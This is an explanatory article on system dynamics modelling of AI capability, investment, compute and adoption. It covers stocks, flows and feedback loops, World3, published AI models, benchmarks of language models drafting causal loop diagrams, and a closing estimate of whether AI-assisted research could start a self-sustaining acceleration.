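# System dynamics models of AI capability, investment and adoption

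## Stocks, flows and feedback loops

System dynamics is a method for simulating how a system changes over time when its parts influence one another in loops. A modeller picks the quantities that build up or run down, writes equations for what fills and drains them, and uses a computer to calculate how they change over months or years. For artificial intelligence, the quantities might be the computing hardware in data centres (compute), the number of people who use AI products, what the systems can do, and how worried the public is. These quantities affect one another, mostly with a delay: money from users pays for compute, compute is used to build better systems, better systems attract more users, and voters may start to object.

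Jay Forrester, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed system dynamics in the mid-1950s. According to the System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics*, managers at General Electric could not explain why employment at their appliance plants in Kentucky rose and fell on a three-year cycle. Forrester worked through the company's hiring and layoff rules by hand and showed that they could produce the cycle without any influence from the wider economy. Lane (2022), in *Fons et origo*, traces the approach to servomechanism theory, the engineering of machines that measure their own error and correct it. Lane treats Forrester's 1961 book, *Industrial Dynamics*, as the founding work of the field. A reviewer of the book, A. Battersby, made a criticism that has persisted to some extent, calling it a "dangerous doctrine" to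 start a simulation from rough judgements about the numbers and use the model to find which ones need improving. The field is still active. *The 2026 International System Dynamics Conference*, held in Delft in July, had papers on nations' control of AI agents and on trust in chatbots.

### Stocks and flows

A stock is a quantity that accumulates and persists. Installed compute is a stock, because the chips running on 31 December are still there on 1 January. A flow is the rate at which a stock rises or falls, such as chips installed or retired per year. The units usually distinguish the two, since a stock is measured in chips, users or dollars and a flow in those units per year.

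Forrester (2009), in *Some Basic Concepts in System Dynamics*, held that every system consists only of stocks and flows, and compared them to a company's accounts, where the balance sheet lists stocks and the profit and loss statement lists flows. Stocks need not be physical. Forrester's examples include a person's reputation and the frustration of a group. Public concern about AI can also be modelled as a stock, but it is much harder to quantify than chips because it has no natural unit.

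The arithmetic is bookkeeping. Paine (2020), in *System Dynamics*, a set of MIT course slides, writes it as an integral:

stock(t) = stock(t₀) + ∫ (inflow − outflow) ds, taken from t₀ to t

In yearly steps, next year's stock equals this year's stock plus inflows minus outflows. A hypothetical AI industry owns 100 units of compute, adds 30 units a year and retires 20. (All the numbers for this industry are illustrative, not estimates.) The stock grows by 10 units every year, to 110, then 120, then 130, because neither flow depends on the stock.

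Both flows now depend on the stock of compute. Revenue from existing compute funds new purchases, so additions equal 30 percent of the stock at the start of each year. A larger stock contains more ageing chips, so retirements equal 20 percent of that same starting stock.

| Year (illustrative) | Fixed flows: added, retired | Stock at year's end | Flows tied to the stock: added, retired | Stock at year's end |
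|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 30, 20 | 110 | 30, 20 | 110 |
| 2 | 30, 20 | 120 | 33, 22 | 121 |
| 3 | 30, 20 | 130 | 36.3, 24.2 | 133.1 |

Both versions give the same result in the first year, and after three years they differ by only 3.1 units, which noisy data could easily hide. After twenty years, the stock reaches 300 units with fixed flows and about 673 in the second version. The second version grows exponentially, by a constant percentage of itself, so it doubles at regular intervals. The doubling time is about 0.7 divided by the growth rate, according to a rule of thumb from MIT OpenCourseWare, so a stock growing at 10 percent a year doubles in about seven years.

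### Feedback, decisions and delays

A reinforcing loop is a closed chain of causes that amplifies a change in either direction. For example, more compute earns more money, which buys more compute, while a fall in compute reduces the money available to replace it. A balancing loop counteracts a change. When there is more compute, more chips wear out and are retired, which lowers compute. A shortage of electricity would also create a balancing loop if new data centres drove up its price and the higher price discouraged further building.

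A stock usually affects a flow through someone's decision. A company, for example, orders chips based on what it knows. Modellers write this behaviour as a decision rule, an equation for how people act on the information they have. A crude rule is "add 30 percent of the present stock each year". In a more realistic one, a cloud company might compare its compute with the amount its customers need and order a third of any shortfall each quarter. The rule need not be the best available. Ford (2019), in *A system dynamics glossary*, connects the practice to Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality, in which people reason only as far as their information and mental effort allow.

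A delay is the time between a cause and its effect. Ford separates material delays, in which something is physically on its way, from information delays, in which beliefs adjust gradually. AI has both. A data centre opens long after a company orders it, and investors may still believe last year's demand forecast well into this year. Some delay is unavoidable. *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo* (2009), a chapter of Donella Meadows's textbook *Thinking in Systems*, points out that a decision based on a stock's level can change only later flows, not those that produced that level.

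Whether a reinforcing loop produces growth depends on its gain, which is the size of a change after one trip round the loop relative to its original size. John Morecroft's textbook *Strategic Modelling and Business Dynamics* explains the calculation in an appendix, using the sales loop from Forrester's market growth model. The modeller cuts the loop at one link, makes a small change there, waits for the stocks to settle, and measures the change that comes back round to it.

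If we cut the link from compute to additions in the invented industry and permanently raise additions by 1 unit a year, compute settles 5 units higher. A fifth of the stock retires each year, so 5 extra units raise retirements by 1 unit a year, which matches the extra additions. With the link restored, those 5 units would lead to additions of 1.5 units a year (30 percent of 5). The gain is therefore 1.5, and each trip around the loop enlarges the change. If additions were only 15 percent of the stock, the gain would be 0.75 and compute would shrink by 5 percent a year, even though the loop would still be reinforcing.

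A loop's gain does not determine its speed. Additions of 3 percent and retirements of 2 percent also give a gain of 1.5, but the stock grows by only 1 percent a year. This distinction is loose in the older literature. For example, *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972), a study of world population and industry, used "gain around the loop" for the 7 percent interest on a bank account, which is a speed.

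A stock's growth depends on its outflow as much as its inflow. In one example from *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo*, a society invests enough to add about 6.7 percent to its machines and factories each year. The stock grows if they last 20 years, stays constant if they last 15 because retirements equal additions, and shrinks if they last 10. An AI company that keeps its chips running longer likewise makes its compute grow faster, even if it buys no extra chips.

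### From a diagram to a model that runs

A simple causal loop diagram of AI development has arrows running from revenue to investment, from investment to compute, from compute to capability, and from capability back to revenue. Each arrow has a plus sign, because more revenue allows more investment, more investment buys more compute, more compute makes more capable systems possible, and customers pay more for those systems. The loop is reinforcing because it has an even number of minus signs (here, none). An odd number would make it balancing.

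The circle linking investment, compute, capability and revenue has no equations, so it cannot be run. It does not show whether the loop's gain is above one or how many years one trip around it takes. A stock-and-flow model also has to distinguish stocks from flows, which the drawing does not. Compute is a stock. Capability is too, if the modeller measures it as, say, the share of a fixed list of office tasks that AI systems complete correctly, since the systems keep that ability even in a year without spending. Revenue and investment are flows, measured in dollars per year. The modeller must then add what the drawing left out. Compute needs an outflow for retired chips, which creates a balancing loop. Converting investment into chips requires a price per chip. The modeller must also give every stock a starting value and decide how long construction takes.

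Forrester thought that even an expert could not predict the behaviour of a five-stock model from its diagram without running a simulation. His favourite evidence came from his model of a city, to which he once added a perfect, free job-training programme that moved people from unskilled to skilled work. Unemployment in the model went up. After a day of tracing causes, he found that employers had stopped doing their own training, that the surplus of skilled workers pushed some of them back into the unskilled pool, and that news of the programme drew unemployed people from other cities. Practitioners told him they had seen such cases, but these anecdotes do little to establish that the model represented cities correctly. The example does show how three individually plausible links can combine to produce a result that the model's own builder had not expected.

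### Four patterns of behaviour

Most of what such models produce comes down to a few shapes, and each shape has a typical cause.

Exponential growth needs a reinforcing loop that outweighs whatever balancing loops act on the same stock, as in the right-hand columns of the table.

A balancing loop with no serious delay makes a stock level off. If the invented industry adds a fixed 30 units of compute a year, perhaps funded by a government budget, and 20 percent of the stock retires each year, compute grows from 100 units to 110, 118 and then 124.4. It gains less each year and approaches 150, where retirements also equal 30.

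S-shaped growth combines the two, with a reinforcing loop dominating at first and a balancing loop taking over as some limit approaches. Suppose good sites for data centres run short, so that additions fall from 30 percent of the stock at 100 units to 20 percent at 500 units. Compute rises by 10 units in the first year, by nearly 16 a year around the halfway mark of 250, and by almost nothing as it nears 500. The spread of an AI product through a fixed population of office workers could follow the same curve, with users recruiting users until few non-users remain. Indriani Noor H. (2018), in *Structure and Behavior of Dynamic Systems*, lecture slides that draw on John Sterman's textbook *Business Dynamics*, gives two conditions for growth to level off smoothly: the balancing loop must contain no significant delay, and the limit must stay fixed.

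The stock overshoots if either condition fails. Suppose first that delivery takes two years. An operator with 100 units of compute wants 150 and orders the whole gap every year. Ignoring retirements for now, it orders 50 units. A year later nothing has arrived, so the gap is still 50 and it orders 50 more. The first delivery brings the stock to 150 and ordering stops, but the second order still arrives and raises the stock to 200. Once retirements have removed the excess, the operator starts ordering again, again too late, and the stock oscillates. Because of the delay, the compute on order is in effect a second stock, which the decision rule ignores.

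Reacting faster may not stabilize a system that has delays. *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo* describes a car dealer whose sales rise permanently by 10 percent. The dealer bases orders on a five-day average of sales, makes up a third of any shortfall with each order, and waits five days for delivery. As a result, the number of cars on the lot swings above and below its target. Averaging sales over two days instead of five makes the swings slightly worse. Correcting the shortfall over two days instead of three makes them much worse, while correcting it over six days greatly reduces them.

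The other way to overshoot is to use up the limit itself, which leads to decline. In the same chapter, an oil company starts with enough oil for 200 years at its first year's rate of extraction. Its capital grows by 5 percent a year, and extraction peaks after about 40 years. Doubling the initial oil postpones the peak by only about 14 years, the time its capital takes to double. With a resource that regrows, such as fish, the outcome depends on how quickly falling catches stop the building of boats. A quick enough response gives a steady harvest, a slower one causes oscillation, and a very slow one wipes out both the fish and the industry. Local consent to data centres might be an AI counterpart to the oil, if every new site used some up and none grew back.

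### World3 and *The Limits to Growth*

The most famous system dynamics model, World3, is about this last pattern. It grew out of a sketch of a world model that Forrester presented in the summer of 1970 to the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, industrialists and officials. An MIT team under his former student Dennis Meadows then built the fuller version and described it in *The Limits to Growth*. World3 connects five stocks (population, capital, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution) through about a hundred causal links and simulates the years 1900 to 2100.

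The "standard run" in *The Limits to Growth* assumed no great change in human values or in how the world economy works, and a 250-year supply of resources at 1970 rates of use. In this run, industry grows until it has depleted much of the resource base. Extraction then takes up more and more capital, investment falls behind depreciation, and industrial output collapses. Population keeps rising for a while because of delays in its age structure, then falls too. When Meadows and colleagues doubled the resources, pollution caused the collapse instead.

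They said they were not forecasting dates. They claimed that the structure of the loops matters far more than the exact numbers, which may shift the timing of a collapse but will not generally turn it into something else. Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025) recount critics' objections to this claim in *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model for Examining the Impact*, a study that adds data centres to World3. One group argued in 1973 that small changes in a few coefficients could swing the model from growth to collapse, and the economist William Nordhaus objected that nobody had fitted the equations to data. The invented industry suggests that both sides were partly right. If its additions fall from 30 to 25 percent of the stock, compute still grows, but more slowly. If they fall to 15 percent, compute declines even though every loop is unchanged, because the gain has dropped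 below one.

Guliyeva and colleagues side with the model's defenders and point to later comparisons with data. In one, covering 1970 to 2000, the world was close to the standard run. In another, with data up to 2020, it was closer to the run with doubled resources and to one with very rapid technical progress. That is a respectable record for a model from 1972. But the dispute over World3 is about the decline it projects, and these comparisons mostly test the earlier period of growth, when quite different models can agree for decades.

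## Choosing the question and the model's boundary

A modeller first decides what the model should explain. A workable question is "If AI companies spend more on chips over the next five years, how much more office work will AI systems be able to do?" It specifies a decision, an outcome and a period, so the modeller can check whether any proposed variable would change the answer. "How will AI develop?" is too broad, because almost anything could belong in the answer.

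The next step is to draw the reference mode, the pattern over time that the model should account for. The pattern can be historical. *Limits to AI Growth* (Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker, 2025) starts from data in which the computing used to train AI systems doubled about every 18 months until 2010 and about every six months from 2010 to 2022. The pattern can also be a feared future, which in the same paper is growth followed by collapse. The choice affects which loops the model needs, since a reinforcing loop alone cannot turn growth into collapse.

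### Inside, outside or left out

The modeller then sorts each candidate variable into one of three groups. The model calculates endogenous variables through its own loops. The modeller supplies exogenous variables as constants or yearly values, and leaves everything else out. In the invented AI industry from the previous section, compute and the chips added and retired each year are endogenous, the price of a chip could be exogenous, and national elections are left out. Leaving elections out assumes that they make no difference to the answer.

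Whether a variable should be exogenous depends on the period the model covers. Over two years, the number of power stations is nearly fixed, so a modeller can reasonably treat it as an input. Over twenty years, demand from data centres may lead utilities to build more power stations, and a fixed number would leave out that feedback loop. A modeller can test each exogenous variable by asking whether anything the model calculates would noticeably change it before the simulation ends.

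The choice of boundary can determine a model's answer before anyone runs it. Suppose capability in the invented industry, measured as before by the share of office tasks done correctly, starts at 20 percent. In one version of the model, the modeller enters a forecast of 26.9 percent after five years. In another, capability rises by 10 percentage points each time compute doubles. If yearly additions stay at 30 percent of the compute stock and retirements at 20 percent, both versions give the same result. If the modeller raises additions to 40 percent, the second version gives about 33.2 percent after five years, but the first still gives 26.9 percent because its forecast doesn't depend on compute.

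| After five years (all numbers illustrative) | Compute | Capability, fed in from outside | Capability, calculated from compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions of 30 percent a year | 161 units | 26.9 percent | 26.9 percent |
| Additions of 40 percent a year | 249 units | 26.9 percent | 33.2 percent |

In the version with the typed-in forecast, extra investment does not raise capability. This result is not evidence about AI, because the modeller ruled out any effect by typing the forecast in. Comparing the model with past data would not reveal the problem, since both versions match that data equally well. The 6.3-point gain in the other version also comes from an assumption, but a critic can compare that assumption with data on compute and performance.

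Even the linked version covers only half of the usual argument about AI progress. Capability depends on compute but doesn't affect anything else in the model, so the model cannot be used to study whether better systems attract the money for more compute. Studying that would require another link, from capability to revenue.

Each variable brought inside the boundary needs an equation, often for something that nobody has measured well, and can be split into further variables without end. Deciding what to include was difficult throughout the development of the AI Safety Camp model, a 2026 simulation of how governments might limit AI. The model includes a variable only if it helps to complete a feedback loop in a researched account of how governance limits capability. It splits a variable into parts only if the variable matters to the model's overall behaviour, its simple form disagrees with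 known patterns, and more inputs would bring it closer to them. These rules kept the model connected to its question, but they also mean that the model's size and detail don't show how much governance matters compared with, say, the supply of chips.

### What modellers have built

System dynamics models of AI are built to answer quite different questions, and only some of them can be run. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and advises on energy, has modelled the energy demand of data centres. En-ROADS, a climate simulator developed with MIT, now has AI features. Roman and Bertolotti modelled boom and bust in AI, and RAND, an American research institute, modelled two competing blocs.

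Conference listings add several more. The proceedings of the Boston meeting, the System Dynamics Society's *The 2025 International System Dynamics Conference* (2025), include a full paper on the DNV model by Onur Ozgun and colleagues, without model files, and a paper with supporting files by Mohammadhashem Moosavihaghighi on AI, inequality and unemployment. Much of the relevant work from the Delft meeting a year later is less complete. The Society lists only abstracts for Jose Lopez and David Keith's work on hype and Jeroen Struben's on the path of AI innovation. Timothy Clancy and Asmeret Naugle's work on AI sovereignty and Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith's on AI and the limits to exponential growth have abstracts and supporting files but no papers.

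| Work | Question | Main quantities | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNV (Ozgun and colleagues, 2025) | How much energy will data centres and AI need? | Energy demand of data centres and AI | Simulation, with a full paper |
| En-ROADS (updated regularly) | How do energy choices, now including AI, affect warming by 2100? | Energy use, emissions, temperature | Simulation that anyone can run in a web browser |
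| Roman and Bertolotti | Could AI go through a boom and bust? | Investment in AI | Simulation |
| RAND | How do two competing blocs fare as they take up AI? | AI adoption in each bloc | Simulation |
| AI Safety Camp (2026) | Can public pressure and regulation limit AI capability? | Capability, control over AI systems, public grievance, regulation | Simulation in Insight Maker, a web-based modelling tool |
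| Moosavihaghighi (2025) | How does AI affect inequality and unemployment? | Inequality, unemployment | Full paper with supporting files |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) | What drives the growth of AI, and what limits it? | Size of models, hardware, investment, hype | Diagrams only, which cannot be run |
| Clancy and Naugle (2026) | How might nations' control of AI agents evolve and affect their power? | National control of AI agents, national power | Abstract and supporting files |
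| Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) | Does AI bring the limits to exponential growth closer? | Growth and its limits | Abstract and supporting files |
| Lopez and Keith (2026) | How does hype behave? | Hype | Abstract only |
| Struben (2026) | How could AI innovation change course in an unequal and finite world? | The direction of AI innovation | Abstract only |

Two models can use the same term and still be hard to compare. In the AI Safety Camp model, "capability" runs from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human abilities. Many of the model's assumptions break down at that point, so it is useful only until AGI arrives, whether that is early or late. En-ROADS runs to 2100, and the diagrams by Bhardwaj and colleagues have no time axis.

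### The limits to AI growth as a diagram

Bhardwaj and colleagues at the University of Toronto set out to describe how AI grows and what might stop it. They combined academic papers with company reports and investigative journalism, and organized the evidence under four perspectives.

Through the technical lens, they looked at scaling laws, which are statistical regularities relating an AI model's performance to its size, training data and compute. They found two barriers, diminishing returns and a shortage of human-written data. Their economic barrier is the gap between spending and revenue. One 2024 estimate was that some of the largest technology companies would need about $600 billion of annual revenue to break even on their AI data centres, and were about $500 billion short. The ecological lens covers electricity, water and emissions, and its barriers are scarce power and accountability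 for environmental damage. The social lens covers the concentration of power in a few companies, badly paid data work and pollution near data centres. Its barrier is organized resistance, such as residents' campaigns against new sites. All of this evidence dates from January 2025 or earlier, so the six barriers describe what looked limiting then.

The main diagram joins these subjects with six reinforcing loops and one balancing loop. In the central reinforcing loop, larger models perform better, better performance attracts capital, and capital pays for larger models. Hype raises investment directly and by increasing competitive pressure on companies, and investment creates more hype. Money also buys hardware, which makes larger models possible, and larger models require more hardware. In the balancing loop, diminishing returns make larger models harder to enlarge further. The diagram treats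 how far scaling can go as exogenous, set by the scaling laws.

Bhardwaj and colleagues interpret this as a case of "limits to growth", one of the field's archetypes. Archetypes are loop structures that recur in many systems and tend to produce the same behaviour. This one produces the S-shaped growth described earlier, and its limit is called the carrying capacity. If growth erodes that capacity, the pattern becomes overshoot and collapse. They suggest AI might follow this pattern if AI-written text spoils the stock of human writing that future models learn from, or if data centres damage the ecosystems that supply them.

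The most consequential boundary choice Bhardwaj and colleagues make is to leave out any effect of harm on growth. In their diagram, investment concentrates power, concentrated power causes social harms, and social harms lower public acceptance of AI, but neither lower acceptance nor environmental damage feeds back to growth. They omitted these links deliberately because they saw no genuine accountability that would justify them. That was a claim about the world in early 2025, and it is in some tension with their own list of barriers, which includes residents organizing against data centres. Presumably they judged this resistance too weak to matter, but the diagram doesn't show how strong any effect is. An arrow from public acceptance to new hardware would add a second balancing loop.

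The treatment of energy is harder to defend. The main diagram has an arrow from resource use to "ecological capacity", which includes the available energy and water, but none from ecological capacity back to hardware. Yet the paper lists energy supply among the limits that already hold AI back. Energy supply is covered in a separate diagram, one of three about how the industry responds to limits.

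Each of the three responses has its own archetype. Greater efficiency can produce a rebound effect, where savings encourage more use. In one projection that Bhardwaj and colleagues cite, training runs in 2030 would be 24 times as power-efficient as the run behind Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model but 5,000 times as large, so they would need about 200 times the power. The response to scarce data is to train on AI-generated text or images. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this a "fix that fails" because the synthetic material can pollute later training data, leaving even less that is usable. They call building more power supply for AI "shifting the burden" because it relieves the shortage but makes the industry more dependent on growing supply and draws attention away from "frugal AI", systems that need less energy to begin with.

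The energy diagram illustrates what is missing without equations. Suppose, for illustration, that the industry is 10 gigawatts short of power and builds 10 gigawatts. If each new gigawatt encourages plans that need another half a gigawatt, the next shortage is 5 gigawatts, then 2.5, and about 20 gigawatts of construction closes the gap. If each new gigawatt encourages plans that need another 1.2 gigawatts, the shortage grows to 12 gigawatts and then 14.4, and construction never catches up. The arrows and signs are the same in both cases, so the diagram alone can't show whether the gap will close. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge this for rebound effects, whose strength, they write, "varies and needs to be established".

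So their diagrams show that AI could be heading for overshoot and collapse, but not how likely that is or when it would happen. Counting six reinforcing loops against one balancing loop doesn't show how likely collapse is either, since a single strong balancing loop can stop all six. The diagrams do make the argument easy to inspect. An appendix gives a reason for every arrow, so a reader who thinks public anger slows construction can point to the missing link. Some modellers are trying to use causal loop diagrams to look for effective places to intervene when the numbers are uncertain, as in a 2026 abstract by Jeroen Uleman and colleagues listed by the System Dynamics Society.

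### Forecasting or thinking

Some modellers value a simulation mainly for its output and treat the diagram as a means of producing it. Others, including the AI Safety Camp modellers, think most of the value lies in working out the causal structure, and use the output mainly to check that the structure makes sense.

A model's numerical output is most useful when someone has to decide on an amount or a date. A utility considering a power station for data centres needs to know how many megawatts they will use and when, which the model's feedback loops alone can't show. A forecast can also be publicly shown to be wrong, which gives its makers a reason to be careful and everyone else a way to compare models. Running a model also catches errors that careful thought misses, as Forrester learned when job training raised unemployment in his city model.

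The case for modelling a system's structure is strongest where nobody has good numbers. Public grievance about AI has no agreed unit, and no government has yet tried to halt the development of highly capable systems, so there is little to calibrate a model against. Critics warn that precise output may then make guesses look more reliable than they are. The AI Safety Camp team replied that writing their assumptions precisely enough to calculate with made them less certain, because it exposed gaps that vaguer language had hidden. People who disagree about AI policy can also use a model to find out which causal link they disagree about.

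However, when a run looked implausible, the team treated that as a reason to reconsider the logic behind it. This catches mistakes, but it can also remove any result the builders did not expect. The rise in unemployment in Forrester's model looked implausible too, and he learned from it because he traced its causes before deciding whether to change the model. A sensible rule would be to explain a surprising run first, and to change the model only if the explanation depends on something false.

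The two purposes call for different tests, and researchers have started to treat them that way. Indu Manickam and Asmeret Naugle presented work on quality targets for different model purposes at the 2025 conference, according to the System Dynamics Society. A model built for thinking does not need to predict when something will happen. But its builders sometimes claim that one policy would work better than another, or that some loop will dominate. Because these are claims about the model's output, they need the same evidence as a forecast.

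### Language models as model builders

Large language models can now draft causal loop diagrams from ordinary text, which makes a first model much quicker to produce. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) gave 11 language models 42 tests. In 24 of these, the language model had to turn plain sentences into arrows with the right signs. The sentences used made-up nouns, in forms like "the more X there are, the fewer Y there are", so that it could not rely on prior knowledge. The other 18 tests asked for a diagram explaining the American Revolution or road rage, with requirements such as including at least eight feedback loops.

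OpenAI's GPT-4.5 preview scored highest, passing 92.9 percent of the tests. The average across all 11 was about 50 percent for translating sentences and 67 percent for following instructions. GPT-4o found every arrow but gave 14 of its 24 translations a wrong sign, always where a sentence described a decrease ("the less X, the fewer Y"). Of the 66 failures to follow instructions, 40 came from including too few feedback loops, a serious fault in system dynamics because a diagram without loops shows only a chain of causes.

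Newer language models can now do most translation correctly. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026) ran 53 diagram tests on models released up to early 2026, all now superseded. The models that ran on their developers' servers passed between 75 and 89 percent of the tests, and each got at least 21 of the 24 translations right. Kimi K2.5, the best of those run on a desktop computer, passed 77 percent. But it passed only one of the eight tests that involved adding links to an existing diagram without disturbing the rest, which is much of a modeller's daily work.

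The results were worse when the tool had to work out which causes matter. For these "causal reasoning" tests, described in *BEAMS* (Metcalf and Schoenberg, 2026), experts first agree on groups of variables and links that any good model of a situation should contain. The tool then reads a short background text and draws its own diagram, and it passes only if it includes everything in the group with the correct signs. In Leitch's study, the models on developers' servers passed between zero and two of the three tests of this kind. Three tests are too few to rank the models, but Metcalf and Schoenberg found the same weakness with a wider set of tests that includes stock-and-flow models. The tools they tested were better at discussing models and drawing basic diagrams than at causal reasoning or fixing errors in equations, and no single language model was best at every kind of task.

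Causal reasoning is the part of these test suites closest to choosing a boundary, but the match is loose. The tests don't penalise extra variables, so a tool could pass with a diagram far too large to be useful. They also supply the background text, whereas a modeller has to decide what to read and whom to ask. Schoenberg and colleagues worry most that a tool may miss causes that are obvious to older people, indigenous societies and people in places with little internet access, because these groups have written less of the text that language models learn from. A modeller who asks a tool to draft a diagram of data-centre growth should therefore still talk to the people who live near the sites.

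## Modelling revenue, investment, compute and capability

In the invented AI industry, companies have so far added 30 percent to their compute each year, and the model has ignored where they get the money. To close the main reinforcing loop, the modeller has to give that money a source. The simplest version has two, revenue that companies reinvest and finance from outside:

change in K per year = sR + F − dK

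K is the stock of compute, measured at purchase cost, so one unit of money buys one unit of compute. R is yearly revenue, and s is the share of revenue that companies spend on new compute. F is yearly outside finance from investors, lenders or the profits of a parent company's older businesses. The last term is retirement, where d is the share of the stock that companies retire each year.

Suppose first that revenue is proportional to compute, so that R = rK. As before, the numbers are illustrative: revenue per unit of compute is r = 0.5, the share of revenue spent on new compute is s = 0.4, and the fraction of compute retired each year is d = 0.2. With 100 units of compute, the industry earns 50 a year, spends 20 of that on new compute and retires 20, so it doesn't grow without outside finance. The loop's gain, sr/d, is exactly 1. The 30 units added each year in the earlier version must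 therefore have been 20 units funded by customers and 10 by investors. To grow by 50 percent in a year, the industry would need 50 units of outside finance, as much as its whole revenue.

Capability affects the loop through r. If better models lead customers to pay twice as much for the output of the same hardware, r rises to 1.0. Reinvested revenue doubles to 40, the gain is 2, and compute grows by 20 percent a year without outside finance. Growing by 50 percent would still require 30 units from investors in the first year, but that is 30 percent of revenue, down from 100 percent.

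### When revenue and compute grow at different rates

Revenue need not be proportional to compute. A more general form is R = rK^q, where q is roughly the percentage by which revenue rises when compute rises by 1 percent. If q is 0.5, a company has to quadruple its compute to double its revenue. In the table, K and R are multiples of the starting 100 units, r is 1.0 and there is no outside finance.

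| Year (illustrative) | Compute if q = 0.5 | Compute if q = 1 | Compute if q = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 5 | 196 | 249 | 374 |
| 10 | 269 | 619 | 22,305 |

With q at 0.5, growth slows and compute approaches 400 units, where retirements equal reinvestment. With q at exactly 1, compute grows exponentially, or declines exponentially if sr is smaller than d. With q at 1.5, an industry that starts below 25 units shrinks, while above that threshold the growth rate keeps rising, from 20 percent in the first year to 44 percent in the fifth and 285 percent in the tenth. Calculating in yearly steps understates this growth. If the stock is updated continuously, compute becomes infinite in just under seven years. No real industry can do that, so some limit missing from the equations would stop the growth first.

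The threshold also affects whether funding losses makes sense. If q is 1.5 and the industry has only 20 units of compute, investors can fund losses until compute passes 25 units and then stop, because it will keep growing without them. If q is 0.5, investors can hold compute above 400 units only while they keep funding losses.

A great deal therefore depends on q, which combines how much capability rises with compute and how much revenue rises with capability. If capability rises by 10 percentage points whenever compute doubles, as assumed earlier, and revenue is proportional to capability, then q is about 0.72 at 100 units of compute, where AI systems complete 20 percent of office tasks, and 0.48 at 200 units, where they complete 30 percent. It falls because the same 10 points are a smaller proportional gain each time. For q to stay at 1, revenue would have to double with every extra 10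 points. That might happen for a while, since a system that can finish a whole job may be worth far more than one that can finish half of it, but assuming so requires evidence about customers.

Such evidence is hard to get. Suppose compute doubles in a year while revenue triples. Comparing the two suggests that q is about 1.6, which would mean runaway growth. But if better algorithms and new sales staff would have raised revenue by half on the old hardware, the extra compute only doubled revenue, and q is 1. Causation also runs both ways, because companies buy compute when they expect to sell more. And some forecasters treat revenue as a sign of capability. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used it as one way to estimate how much effective compute would be needed to automate coding. That may work for a forecast, but a modeller who measures capability by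 revenue cannot then estimate how capability affects revenue.

### The research loop

A company can also get more out of its existing chips by improving its algorithms. Effective compute is A × K, where A is algorithmic efficiency. If a new training method reaches the same capability with half the compute, A doubles. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that A has grown about 700-fold since 2019, based on the compute needed to match the training performance of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

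A is a stock, and its inflow is the improvements that researchers find each year. That inflow depends on the number of researchers, on A itself and on AI capability. A matters because past discoveries can make the next one easier, or harder if the easy ones are gone. Capability matters because AI systems now write code, run experiments and fix errors for the people who improve them. This creates a second reinforcing loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI helps researchers improve the algorithms. This loop can operate without any revenue.

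Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would produce what they call self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that A grows at an ever higher rate while staff and compute stay fixed. Their condition is

a + bc > 1

where a is the percentage by which the yearly flow of improvements rises when A is 1 percent higher and nothing else changes, b is the percentage by which it rises when capability is 1 percent higher, and c is the percentage by which capability rises when A is 1 percent higher. Economists call such numbers elasticities. If the sum is below 1, the growth rate falls over time. At exactly 1, growth is exponential.

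Growth speeds up when the elasticity is above one. This is a stricter test than a loop gain above one, which produces growth but doesn't necessarily make it speed up. With r at 1.0, the compute loop has a gain of 2, yet its growth stays at 20 percent a year because q is 1.

In industries from farming to semiconductors, a is well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more researchers. The AI link therefore has to make up the difference. If a were 0.5, for example, bc would have to exceed 0.5. Even research without any humans could slow down if each improvement made the next one much harder to find, which is why Cunningham and colleagues reject the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an explosion of intelligence.

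Revenue strengthens the research loop by paying for more hardware. When Cunningham and colleagues include this, growth accelerates if three terms sum to more than 1:

| Channel | Strength |
|---|---|
| More capable AI improves algorithms | bc / (1 − a) |
| Revenue pays for training compute and data | y(t + h) |
| Revenue pays for experiments and for AI systems that do research | cy(e + i) / (1 − a) |

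Here y is the percentage by which revenue rises with 1 percent more capability, while t and h are the percentages by which capability rises with 1 percent more training compute and 1 percent more data, respectively. Similarly, e and i are the percentages by which algorithmic improvement rises with 1 percent more compute for experiments and 1 percent more compute for running AI researchers. The product yt is the exponent q from the investment loop. An industry with a q of 0.5 would level off if the investment loop acted alone, but it could still accelerate if the other terms added 0.6, for example. The formula assumes that investment rises in proportion to revenue, so it does not account for investors changing their minds.

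### How close the research loop is to accelerating

To quantify the research loop alone, Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been tripling every year. Under these assumptions, the loop accelerates if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so for the loop to accelerate, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15 percent more productive.

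The actual gain per point appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. That comes to about 9 percent per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high.

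Both the threshold and the 9 percent figure are uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as in one estimate Cunningham and colleagues list, the same formula gives a threshold of only about 7 percent per point, and 9 percent would be enough. At 2.5-fold growth, another listed estimate, the threshold is about 18 percent. The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year. If the first eight points had added only 3 percent each, the latest eight would have added about 15.5 percent each, which is roughly the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

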